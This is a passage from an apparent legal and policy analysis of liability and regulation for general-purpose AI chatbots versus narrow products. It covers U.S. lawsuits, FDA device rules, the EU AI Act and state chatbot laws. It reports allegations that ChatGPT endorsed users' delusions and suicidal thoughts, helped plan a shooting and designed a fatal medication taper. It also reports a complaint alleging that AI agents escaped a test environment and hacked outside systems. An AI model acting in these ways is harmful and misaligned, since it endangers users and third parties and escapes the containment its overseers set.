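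The coordinated suits concern GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model that allegedly reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The plaintiffs object to its tendency to agree with users, which can do harm in a conversation about philosophy, medicine or a suspicious neighbor. Because they allege a flaw that affects every use, they do not have to prove that OpenAI foresaw each subject users would raise, and they avoid most of the argument that a general-purpose developer cannot anticipate particular uses.

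Two other suits concern the deaths of Suzanne Adams and her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed her and then himself in August 2025. ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that her estate is suing in state court and his in federal court. Both estates allege much the same flaw in ChatGPT, but hers must also persuade the court that OpenAI owed a duty of care to someone who was not the user.

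OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause Soelberg's case because of the state case. He refused in April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). His ruling dealt with the overlap between the lawsuits and did not address foreseeability or duty.

### A medicine schedule

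A suit from late 2026 resembles the father's story. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that she died after ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that was keeping her alive. They say ChatGPT was practicing medicine without a license, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

This theory directly counters the argument that no profession's standards can cover a product with so many uses. The parents are in effect arguing that a chatbot should meet a doctor's standards whenever it does a doctor's work, whatever else people use it for. If courts agree, they would hold a general-purpose model to a different standard of care for each kind of task, and its breadth would protect it very little in medicine. OpenAI could respond that it never offered to act as anyone's doctor, which will be more convincing if its advertising did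 not encourage people to ask about their health.

### The shooting at Florida State University

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, who pleaded not guilty. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026. Her *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT identified Ikner's guns from photographs and explained how to operate them. She claims that his conversations, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that he was planning an attack.

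Elizabeth Mall, a bystander whom the gunman wounded, filed a second suit in July. Her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) argues, in a section on foreseeability, that OpenAI knew or should have known that ChatGPT could give advice on crimes and weapons and could miss warning signs spread over several conversations. As evidence, Mall cites internal tests, earlier incidents, news reports and whistleblowers. She also lists sixteen precautions. Most, such as detecting risk across conversations or having people review dangerous ones, would work for many uses at once. One is delaying a release when tests reveal safety concerns, so the suit also challenges the decision to release the model. Weil doubts that negligence law covers that decision.

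OpenAI publicly answered with a version of the general-tool defense. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available on the internet and had not encouraged anything illegal, Martin (2026) reports in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. He also called ChatGPT a general-purpose tool, according to Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting*.

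OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss Joshi's suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing about the shooter's plan and no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company has also denied that ChatGPT is a product. Joshi has responded to a free-speech defense too, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. As of early December 2026, the judge does not appear to have ruled on any of these arguments.

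None of these defenses formally depends on ChatGPT having many uses, but its many uses make the first defense more believable. Students ask when the student union is busiest because they want a table, and hunters ask how a shotgun works. Mall says Ikner also used ChatGPT for homework, workout routines and advice on clothes. Each alarming request came among many ordinary ones and had a possible innocent explanation.

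ChatGPT's breadth also put the warning signs in one place. A gun-identification app would have received only the photographs, and a campus guide only the question about the student union. According to Mall, ChatGPT received both, along with Ikner's accounts of loneliness and depression and his questions about earlier school shootings. Its memory feature, on by default, also lets it draw on past conversations. OpenAI can still say that no employee had read any of this, so Joshi and Mall argue that the product's design was at fault for not recognizing the danger or alerting someone who would.

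OpenAI's own policies make it harder to argue that such a user was unforeseeable. Mall quotes a company statement that OpenAI sends the conversations of people planning to harm others to trained reviewers, who may refer an imminent threat to the police. A company that has a team for such users has foreseen that kind of user, even if it did not know about Ikner specifically.

Foreseeing the category may still not be enough, because American law generally does not require people to warn strangers about someone else's plans. The two sides therefore describe the case differently. OpenAI calls it a failure to warn, for which the plaintiffs would usually need to show a special relationship between the company and the shooter. The plaintiffs say that a dangerous product took part in the planning, which would bring the case under the ordinary duty to avoid creating risks. The judge's choice between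 these descriptions could matter more than what ChatGPT's other users were doing.

### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two relatives and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. Staff debated whether to tell the police, but the company did not tell them, and she opened a second account. The province says OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to alert the authorities, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. By the fall, survivors, victims' families and the province were all suing OpenAI in California.

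These plaintiffs can plead the strongest kind of foreseeability, because OpenAI employees had noticed this particular user eight months before the attack. In the Florida cases, the dispute is over what the company should have noticed. Since OpenAI had already banned this user, describing ChatGPT as a general tool does not make her unforeseeable.

OpenAI has therefore fought on other grounds. In September it argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In a motion that became public on December 7, it denied having a psychotherapist's special duty to warn (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*). That duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's highest court held that a therapist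 whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

Generality may help OpenAI more on the question of a special relationship than anywhere else in these cases. A therapist has one role, and the duty to the patient follows from it. ChatGPT can be both a tutor and a confidant, so OpenAI can argue that it has no special relationship with any user. The seller of an app marketed as a therapist would find that much harder to argue. But the protection would come from the role that the seller claims for its product, so the seller of a narrow dosing calculator could rely on it too.

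OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The company offers these figures as evidence of care, but a jury could also see the refusals as evidence that the system repeatedly detected something dangerous. OpenAI adds that her use fell by more than 90 percent after she complained about the newer model's answers. If so, ChatGPT may have contributed less to the attack than the plaintiffs claim.

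The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, had not ruled on the question of legal duty when that motion became public. Her December 3 order decided only that the public could see most of the chat log passages in the court papers.

Another California suit also depends on what OpenAI knew about one user. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that an anonymous woman says her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to write false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. Her claims in Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) include negligent entrustment, the theory that applies when someone hands their car keys to a drunk friend. It suits a general-purpose product because the fault lies in letting a particular person have something that, like a car, has many good uses.

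In April 2026, a judge ordered that the man's account stay blocked and that OpenAI give the woman's lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI says it suspended the account the day it first learned of the situation, while her lawyer says the company refused to act for months. The emergency order did not decide who was right or whether OpenAI was liable.

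### The states' suits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. The suits share lawyers and long passages of text. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were not and, relatedly, of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable" (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They cite help with violence, encouragement of suicide and delusions, and bad medical and tax advice. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

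Foreseeability matters much less in a deception case, which is mostly about whether the company's statements would mislead consumers. A state does not usually have to show that the company should have expected a particular person to suffer a particular injury. The states cite whistleblowers to show that OpenAI knew of the dangers, but they use that knowledge mainly as evidence that its reassurances were false.

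Broad promises may also count against a developer. If OpenAI calls a general assistant reliable, a state can use a wrong dose, a bad tax answer and an encouraged delusion as evidence that the claim is false, whereas it would need to find wrong doses to disprove the same claim about a dosing calculator. OpenAI could avoid this by promising less, without making the model any narrower.

Florida had filed its own suit in June, and a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Similar claims are now before courts in nine states, so the results may differ. Even if the states win, they may obtain penalties and changes to the product without settling what a developer owes an injured person.

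### Agents that nobody told to do harm

In all the cases above, OpenAI or Character.AI can point to something a user did. The developers have no user to blame in a California lawsuit from November 2026, in which four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over AI agents that acted on their own. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a protected environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI allegedly discovered this days later.

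The complaint also alleges that agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and filed a false report with the Philadelphia police.

The groups allege that harm was foreseeable, relying almost entirely on what the defendants and their executives have published. They quote Anthropic's chief executive putting the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. They also cite Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. They conclude from such statements that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems and should stop until they can.

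The usual defenses for general-purpose tools apply poorly to these incidents. If an agent breaks out during a company's own tests, no customer has misused it and no downstream firm has altered it. Pointing to the agent's many lawful uses does not explain why it could reach the internet. The companies can still say that they could not have predicted the particular target. Abungu answers that developers who choose unpredictable designs should bear the consequences, and this argument is stronger when the developer was also running the agent.

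The complaint is still a poor test of the liability shield because it seeks a court order under California's unfair competition law, not compensation. The groups also combine different harms, from a bypassed paywall to human extinction. A judge may accept that the companies should have foreseen agents breaking into websites, but doubt that such break-ins foreshadow human extinction or justify stopping five companies' work. A suit by a hospital patient injured by one agent's intrusion would raise the foreseeability question much more clearly. Iowa's suit comes somewhat closer to doing so because it includes a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

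### Comparing Character.AI with OpenAI

If generality reduces developers' liability, a companion service should do worse in court than a general assistant. The record so far loosely fits that prediction. Character.AI failed to get most of Garcia's case dismissed and then settled it, while OpenAI is still contesting its main cases and has not lost a reported ruling on whether it owed a duty of care. But that difference could easily have other causes.

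Character.AI asked Conway to dismiss the case and lost, whereas OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint and left its defenses for later, so it had no such ruling to lose. Garcia and the Raines make similar claims, since both blame design choices that allegedly kept a vulnerable teenager talking. The developer of a general assistant could also have raised Character.AI's speech defense.

The companies differ in other ways that matter to a jury. Character.AI was designed for emotional attachment and was popular with teenagers, while ChatGPT has far more users, most of whom use it for other things. A larger number of lawsuits against OpenAI is therefore weak evidence about its liability per user. Character.AI is also an imperfect example of a narrow system, because it was narrow only in the purpose for which people mostly used it. Its users could invent almost any character, and the underlying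 model could discuss almost anything.

The companies' finances may explain the outcomes of these lawsuits better than the law does. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in 2026, and it can afford years of litigation. Character.AI declared bankruptcy that October. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company and leaves plaintiffs to share its remaining assets with other creditors, so later plaintiffs may never get a ruling on their claims. A small company may also settle a case that a rich one would fight, even if both have the same chance of winning.

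A fairer comparison would need decisions on the same question in two cases from one state with similar injuries, one involving a general assistant and the other a narrow product. No such pair exists yet.

### What settlements and early rulings leave open

Settlement amounts would be some of the best evidence of whether general-purpose AI faces less liability. Suppose the company behind a companion chatbot settles a $10 million claim for $6 million, and the company behind a general assistant settles a nearly identical claim for $3 million. Part of the difference might be due to the assistant's generality, although it would also reflect how much each company feared publicity and how long each could afford to fight. Character.AI and Google kept their settlement terms private, so outsiders can't make even this rough comparison. Settlements also keep internal documents out of a public trial, including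 any that show what a company had foreseen.

Some plaintiffs will probably refuse to settle, and a jury may then hear how a chatbot was designed. Martin notes that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to children who used their services. Like chatbots, those services have many harmless uses. But the verdict concerned social media, and judges may take a quite different view of text that a company's own model generates.

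By early December 2026, no American appeals court had decided whether a chatbot's developer owes a duty of care to its users, let alone to the people those users attack. Appeals courts also had not decided whether a chatbot is a product, whether its answers are protected speech, or whether Section 230 covers them. Joshi argues in the complaint that Section 230 does not, because OpenAI helps create ChatGPT's answers. If a court rejects the claims on any of these grounds, it may never consider how general the chatbot is, and developers of narrow chatbots would benefit from the ruling too.

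## Rules that turn on a product's intended purpose

Regulators already treat the two products in the father's story differently, however courts rule on negligence. Many safety rules apply only if a company intends its product for a regulated use, such as diagnosing or treating disease. The dosing company can hardly sell a children's dosing calculator without stating a medical use, but the chatbot company can advertise help with everyday tasks and never mention medicine, and its chatbot can still tell the father how much paracetamol to give.

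Suppose permission to sell a medical product costs $4 million. With 200,000 users, the dosing company pays $20 per user. The chatbot company pays nothing, even if 1 percent of its 500 million users, or 5 million people, ask it about doses. This advantage is easier to see than any in negligence law because it doesn't depend on a jury or on how a judge describes the harm. But it is a saving on regulation, and it reduces the company's liability only if it also lowers what the company pays to people it injures.

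### From a broken rule to a lawsuit

In most American states, a company that breaks a safety law without an excuse has automatically failed to take reasonable care, a doctrine called negligence per se. This applies only if the law is meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. In other states, jurors may treat the violation as evidence of carelessness. If the dosing company skipped a test that a safety rule required, the family can cite the violation, but if the rule never applied to the chatbot company, the family has to prove what a careful developer would have done.

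Failing to get permission is weaker evidence of carelessness than skipping a test. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman became paralyzed after treatment by a chiropractor with no license to practice medicine. New York's highest court held that the missing license did not show carelessness, so she had to prove that he treated her without proper skill. The state legislature later changed this rule for unlicensed doctors. The dosing company could argue that a missing permit did not make the dose wrong. Courts disagree about whether victims can base negligence per se on federal medical device rules, because Congress left enforcing those rules to the government.

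Regulation can even protect a company that makes narrow AI. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients mostly cannot sue under state law over the design or warnings of a device that federal regulators approved through their most demanding process. The maker of a chatbot that never went through that process has no such defense. But most medical software reaches the market through an easier process, which usually leaves patients free to sue.

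### What counts as intending a medical use

The FDA can regulate software as a medical device if the maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* defines intended use by "objective intent." Evidence of that intent includes labels, advertisements, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. The FDA can also consider whether the seller knows that customers use the product for a purpose not mentioned in its labels or advertisements.

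The agency defended this approach in the Federal Register (2021) against a commenter who wanted only promotional claims to count. It said companies could then escape regulation by omitting claims or making false ones. In one case it cited, the sellers of a cocaine substitute had labeled it "incense" and "not for drug use." In another, people had sold balloons of laughing gas in the parking lot at a rock concert, and the judge thought the lack of any label might strengthen the evidence against them.

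Under an exception for devices already legally on the market, a company's knowledge that doctors use its device in a new way does not by itself show that the company intends that use. A company whose general chatbot has never been through any FDA process cannot rely on this exception. On paper, then, a company that knows millions of people ask its chatbot about their symptoms has less protection than the maker of an authorized device.

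Having a broad product still helps the chatbot company, because the company's knowledge of a use is only one piece of evidence about the product's intended purpose. A chatbot has many innocent uses, like the sugar in *Falcone* and unlike balloons of laughing gas at a concert, which have one obvious use.

The FDA has also been more lenient in practice than its regulation requires. In January 2026, Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, discussed software that simply provides information, "like ChatGPT or Google," and said, "we're not going to outrun that lion." According to MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools*, he promised to guard against major safety concerns but not to shut down a product over one inaccurate result. Guidance the agency issued that month left low-risk wellness products unregulated unless their makers implied a medical use. The Congressional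 Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* notes that this guidance does not specifically address AI.

### Woebot

Woebot was a chatbot built to help people with anxiety and similar problems, using techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy. It launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017. In 2021, the FDA gave Woebot Health's treatment for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to speed up review but does not permit sales. The company retired the app on June 30, 2025. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) had announced the shutdown that spring.

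The founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorization, according to *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025). Those requirements were a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI. When it did, it faced a second problem, because the FDA had not explained how developers should test products built on large language models. Darcy kept a team of nine to work on something new that would avoid FDA regulation.

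Meanwhile, general chatbots were giving emotional support to millions of people (*Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs*, 2025). Their developers typically marketed them as productivity tools, so the device rules did not apply to them. The purpose-built product therefore faced a regulatory burden that its general competitors did not.

But regulation may not be the whole explanation. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* also attributes Woebot's shutdown to a general preference for more adaptive, generative systems. Woebot appears to have relied on scripted replies until the end, so it might have lost users to ChatGPT even if authorization had been free. Woebot's founder also had some reason to blame the regulator rather than the product.

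Another therapy app, Yara, closed for different reasons. Its founder told Fortune (2025) that the safety problem was "too big for a small startup to tackle on its own." Yara had run out of money in July 2025, and he had been reluctant to approach an interested investor because of his concerns. Stricter rules for general chatbots would not have solved the safety problem.

The FDA had not settled the question by late 2026. In November 2025, its advisers discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression, according to Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025). In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper proposes no change in policy, according to the FDA web page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative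 AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

The FDA's paper suggests judging risk by what the software does and how serious a wrong answer would be. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not say which functions make software a device. Covington also expects formal guidance to be months or years away. Darcy's complaint about missing guidance was therefore still largely justified a year after Woebot closed.

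A startup that builds a narrow product on a general-purpose model also takes on some of the model's testing problems. The FDA usually expects extensive tests on a representative sample of inputs. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency conceding that generative AI may accept too many possible inputs for this to be practical. The startup may also know little about how the developer trained the model or when the model will change. The FDA still expects the startup to evaluate the finished device. One idea in the paper is that the model's developer could volunteer information for the startup to cite.

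### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission based its 2021 proposal for the AI Act on intended purpose. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) describes two groups of "high-risk" systems that would carry the heaviest duties. The first was AI in products that already had safety laws, such as medical devices and toys, and the second was systems intended for sensitive areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement. A narrow program for ranking job applicants clearly belonged in the second group, but a language model that could rank applicants did not clearly belong in either if its developer had not stated that purpose.

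Later that year Slovenia, then chairing the member governments' negotiations, proposed that selling a general-purpose system should not by itself bring a company under the Act. Whoever gave the system a regulated purpose would have the duties. The governments later agreed on a stricter text. If a general-purpose system might be used in high-risk ways, its provider would have the duties that apply to high-risk systems. But the provider could avoid them by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, if it did so in good faith and had no reason to expect misuse.

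The AI Now Institute warned that this kind of exemption could let developers escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer. The good-faith condition would have limited the exemption. A company whose chatbot answers thousands of questions a day about job applicants could hardly have claimed that it had no reason to expect that use, though a developer that published its model's weights and never saw how people used them could have claimed this more easily.

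The final Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, whatever the models' stated purpose. Developers must document their models, give information to firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The most capable models count as posing "systemic risk," and their developers must also test the models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025. Makers of narrow models have none of these duties, so in this part of the Act generality increases a developer's obligations.

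The duties on general-purpose developers are quite different from those on high-risk systems. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to manage the risks of that use, check the quality of its data and arrange for human oversight. A general-purpose developer can meet its own duties without measuring how well its model ranks applicants. Wang and colleagues argue that rules aimed at general-purpose models tend to be broad but shallow, because a model's uses all have only technical features in common, such as the model's size.

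The Act also defines intended purpose more narrowly than the FDA does. Its definition covers what the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents, but does not expressly include what the provider knows about actual use. *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* warns that a chatbot marketed for general use may therefore avoid the checks that high-risk systems need before sale, even if people in crisis use it. A related weakness is that a manufacturer's intent does not always determine what a language model produces, as the British medicines regulator (MHRA) observes in its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*.

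### When another firm changes the model or its purpose

The pharmacy startup could take on duties under the AI Act in two ways. If it changes the model enough, it becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model. If it gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it hasn't changed the model.

The first will rarely happen. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm generally becomes a new provider only if its changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 percent as much as the original training. It also cites research showing that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. The startup could therefore remove the check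 on a child's weight while staying far below the threshold.

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a computing threshold with an assessment of whether the change creates or increases a risk. They also suggest keeping a copy of the original model. If the startup's version omits a question about the child's weight that the original includes, the startup's changes probably caused the fault. Hacker and Holweg would generally not hold the original developer responsible for risks that come only from how someone else applies the model, unless the developer failed to give adequate instructions or warnings. They add that a firm may count as a model's manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive if it substantially modifies the model.

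Making the firm that chooses a product's purpose responsible is reasonable when that firm knows the field and can test the product for that purpose. It works less well if that firm is a startup that cannot see how the developer trained the model. It also does not cover a father who uses the developer's own chatbot for a purpose no company has stated.

### Companion and therapy chatbots in three states

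California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers "companion chatbots," which it defines mainly by what they can do. The definition includes AI that gives humanlike answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. A general assistant that remembers earlier chats and discusses loneliness appears to qualify, even if its developer sells it for work. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so it is harder to avoid for a general assistant, which has other uses, than for a narrow product.

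SB 243 requires crisis prevention protocols, disclosures and annual reports, according to *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*. It also lets people injured by a violation sue under the statute itself, without relying on negligence per se, for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A developer could still argue that answering the occasional lonely user does not amount to meeting social needs.

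Utah's 2025 law on "mental health chatbots," HB 452, covers generative AI that holds conversations like those between a patient and a therapist. It applies only if the supplier presents the chatbot as able to provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. Woebot's advertising would have met this condition, but the law exempts bots that give only scripted answers. A general assistant is probably not covered if its developer makes no such claims. Someone could still argue that a reasonable person would believe it can provide therapy, especially if it acts like a therapist when asked.

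Illinois went further in August 2025 by banning companies from providing or advertising therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The law defines therapy broadly, to include services that improve someone's mental health, but exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. The maker of a general assistant would probably try to rely on that exemption. A company that calls its product an AI therapist breaks the law, but a general chatbot could probably have much the same conversation legally. The state could still argue that the chatbot's maker is "providing" therapy, though its case would be weaker.

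### Uses that nobody has to advertise

One reply to the complaint about Woebot is that these rules mostly depend on what a company claims, not on how broad its model is. A general-purpose developer that advertises therapy is subject to them, while a narrow company can avoid them by promising less. The FDA's examples of general wellness include claims to "promote relaxation or manage stress," according to Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026). *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) finds that the vast majority of AI mental health systems operate without regulatory authorization, so narrow products evidently avoid the rules too.

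OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to help people understand test results and prepare for appointments, using health records that they upload. The company says the product is not for diagnosis or treatment. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that this disclaimer does not settle what the product is intended for, because the FDA can also consider its design and what OpenAI knows about its users. They would treat the lack of safeguards against self-diagnosis as evidence that OpenAI intends that use.

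The argument based on the product's design is strongest for features made for health, such as uploading medical records. The argument based on missing safeguards goes too far, since a search engine also lets people diagnose themselves. But ChatGPT Health shows how a general-purpose developer can lose its legal advantage, because it becomes more like the dosing company as it builds and promotes a separate health product.

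The reply is less convincing when the developer doesn't need to advertise. A therapy app that cannot mention therapy will struggle to find customers, but a general chatbot already has users who came for its many other uses. If it has 500 million users and 2 percent of them turn to it for emotional support, it serves 10 million people this way without its developer having made any claim about mental health.

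The rules don't necessarily push companies to build broader models. Woebot Health responded by planning a product that would avoid FDA oversight. It could do this by changing what the product does or what the company claims about it, and either change costs much less than training a general-purpose model.

Authorization also has commercial value for some companies that make narrow AI. McGuireWoods reports that in June 2026 UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical software to use language models that talk directly to patients. UpDoc sells to healthcare organizations, which may pay more for a product that can lawfully claim a medical use. Woebot, by contrast, offered its app to the public without a prescription, and its competitors included general chatbots that needed no clearance.

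## Whether liability or commerce drives breadth, and whether breadth adds risk

Training a general-purpose model just to avoid lawsuits would be expensive, and companies would have strong commercial reasons to train one even if nobody could sue over AI.

### Why companies would build broad models anyway

A developer can sell one general-purpose model in many markets. Suppose it costs $1 billion to train and another $10 million to adapt to each market, while a narrow model costs $100 million per market. For eleven markets, narrow models are slightly cheaper, at $1.1 billion in total compared with $1.11 billion for the general-purpose model. For twelve or more, the general-purpose model is cheaper.

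Now suppose breadth also saves the developer $10 million in liability in each market. The general-purpose model becomes cheaper at eleven markets instead of twelve. A company that plans to sell in five markets, or in fifty, makes the same choice as before. With these invented numbers, liability changes the decision only for a company that was already close to the break-even point.

Broad training can also make a model better at a single job. A father may write that his toddler has been burning up since lunch and weighed 26 pounds at the last checkup. A model that has seen only dosing records could not make sense of that message, but a model that has learned from a huge range of text can. That gives the pharmacy startup a reason to build on a general-purpose model even though it sells only a dosing assistant. (For the arithmetic itself, a simple calculator is more reliable.)

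### Revenue and legal bills

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October to sell shares to the public. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its money on hand at $131 billion.

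The largest legal bill in press coverage of Anthropic's IPO filing is a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which the company's insurance did not fully cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The settlement equals roughly four-fifths of Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for the third quarter, which was about $1.8 billion based on the 11 percent margin Mowshowitz cites. It equals about eight days of that quarter's revenue, but profit is a better comparison because revenue also has to pay for computing power and staff.

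Copyright claims do not depend on whether a developer foresaw an injury, so the settlement doesn't show whether developers of general-purpose AI face less liability for injuries they couldn't foresee. If anything, copyright law makes broader models more expensive to build, because a general-purpose model needs far more training text than a dosing model does.

Claims over harm to users could also become large. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle 47 states' claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict teenagers (Ortutay 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). That was about 8.5 percent of its 2025 revenue. Oregon is now seeking $2.035 billion from OpenAI for allegedly endangering children and misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety (Duncan 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against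 OpenAI*).

Oregon's demand against OpenAI comes to about $480 per resident. Virginia valued its share of the Meta settlement at $353 million, or about $40 per resident. At that rate, OpenAI would owe Oregon about $170 million. The comparison shows how far a demand can exceed what a state eventually accepts, but it is not a forecast, because the two cases involve different products and evidence.

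These totals make it unlikely that liability is the main reason general-purpose models exist. Liability could still affect whether a developer adds a new use, because that decision depends on what the use itself earns, which may be a tiny part of the developer's revenue. A $2 billion judgment would discourage breadth only if a narrower product would have avoided it. A companion app that endangered children and misled their parents could face much the same lawsuit as ChatGPT.

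### What lawsuits have changed

The clearest signs that liability affects design involve children. Under the proposed settlement, Meta will check users' ages, cap the time children spend on Facebook and Instagram, and stop sending them notifications during school hours. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, the month after the Raines sued. That November, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters.

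The timing suggests that lawsuits contributed, but both AI companies also faced bad publicity and pressure from regulators. The Meta terms are better evidence, because the company accepted them to end a trial. These changes all limited who could use a product, or how, but none made the underlying technology less general.

Developers also restrict their models in cases that fear of lawsuits is unlikely to explain. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages in 2019, citing the danger of misuse, years before families began suing the company over injuries. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan,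 2026). A company that wanted only to reduce its legal costs would probably not have risked that conflict with the government.

Anthropic tells investors that it may delay, restrict or withhold a model if testing raises concerns, and that this could hurt its competitive position. It lists liability, regulation and lost trust as possible consequences of a severe incident, so readers cannot tell from the filing how much liability contributes to such decisions. The Associated Press counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335 in Anthropic's filing, against 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The length of the warnings is little help either, because companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, since shareholders may sue over one they left out.

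Sellers reports that Anthropic has agreed to cover other parties' losses without an upper limit (uncapped indemnities). If those agreements extend to injuries caused by customers' products, Anthropic has accepted some of the liability that general-purpose developers are often accused of pushing onto smaller firms. Its exposure would then grow as customers found more uses for its models.

### What a model may do and what it can do

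A developer worried that its model will give wrong doses can train it to refuse questions about children's medicines, or add a filter that blocks them. Either measure limits what the model is allowed to do but leaves most of the relevant knowledge in place. The developer could instead leave medical texts out of the training data, which would make the model itself less capable in medicine.

Refusing risky questions is usually much cheaper than training a narrower model. If answers about drug doses earn $1 million a year and bring $6 million in liability, refusing them saves the developer $5 million a year. Training a separate model without medical knowledge might cost $100 million and would also worsen its answers about biology, nutrition and first aid. Even a strong threat of liability would therefore lead most developers to add refusals without narrowing the model's training.

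In the epilepsy lawsuit, the parents allege that ChatGPT helped their daughter cut her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). To prevent such cases, OpenAI could have ChatGPT refer anyone who wants to stop a seizure medicine to a doctor. It would not need to build a model without knowledge of lamotrigine.

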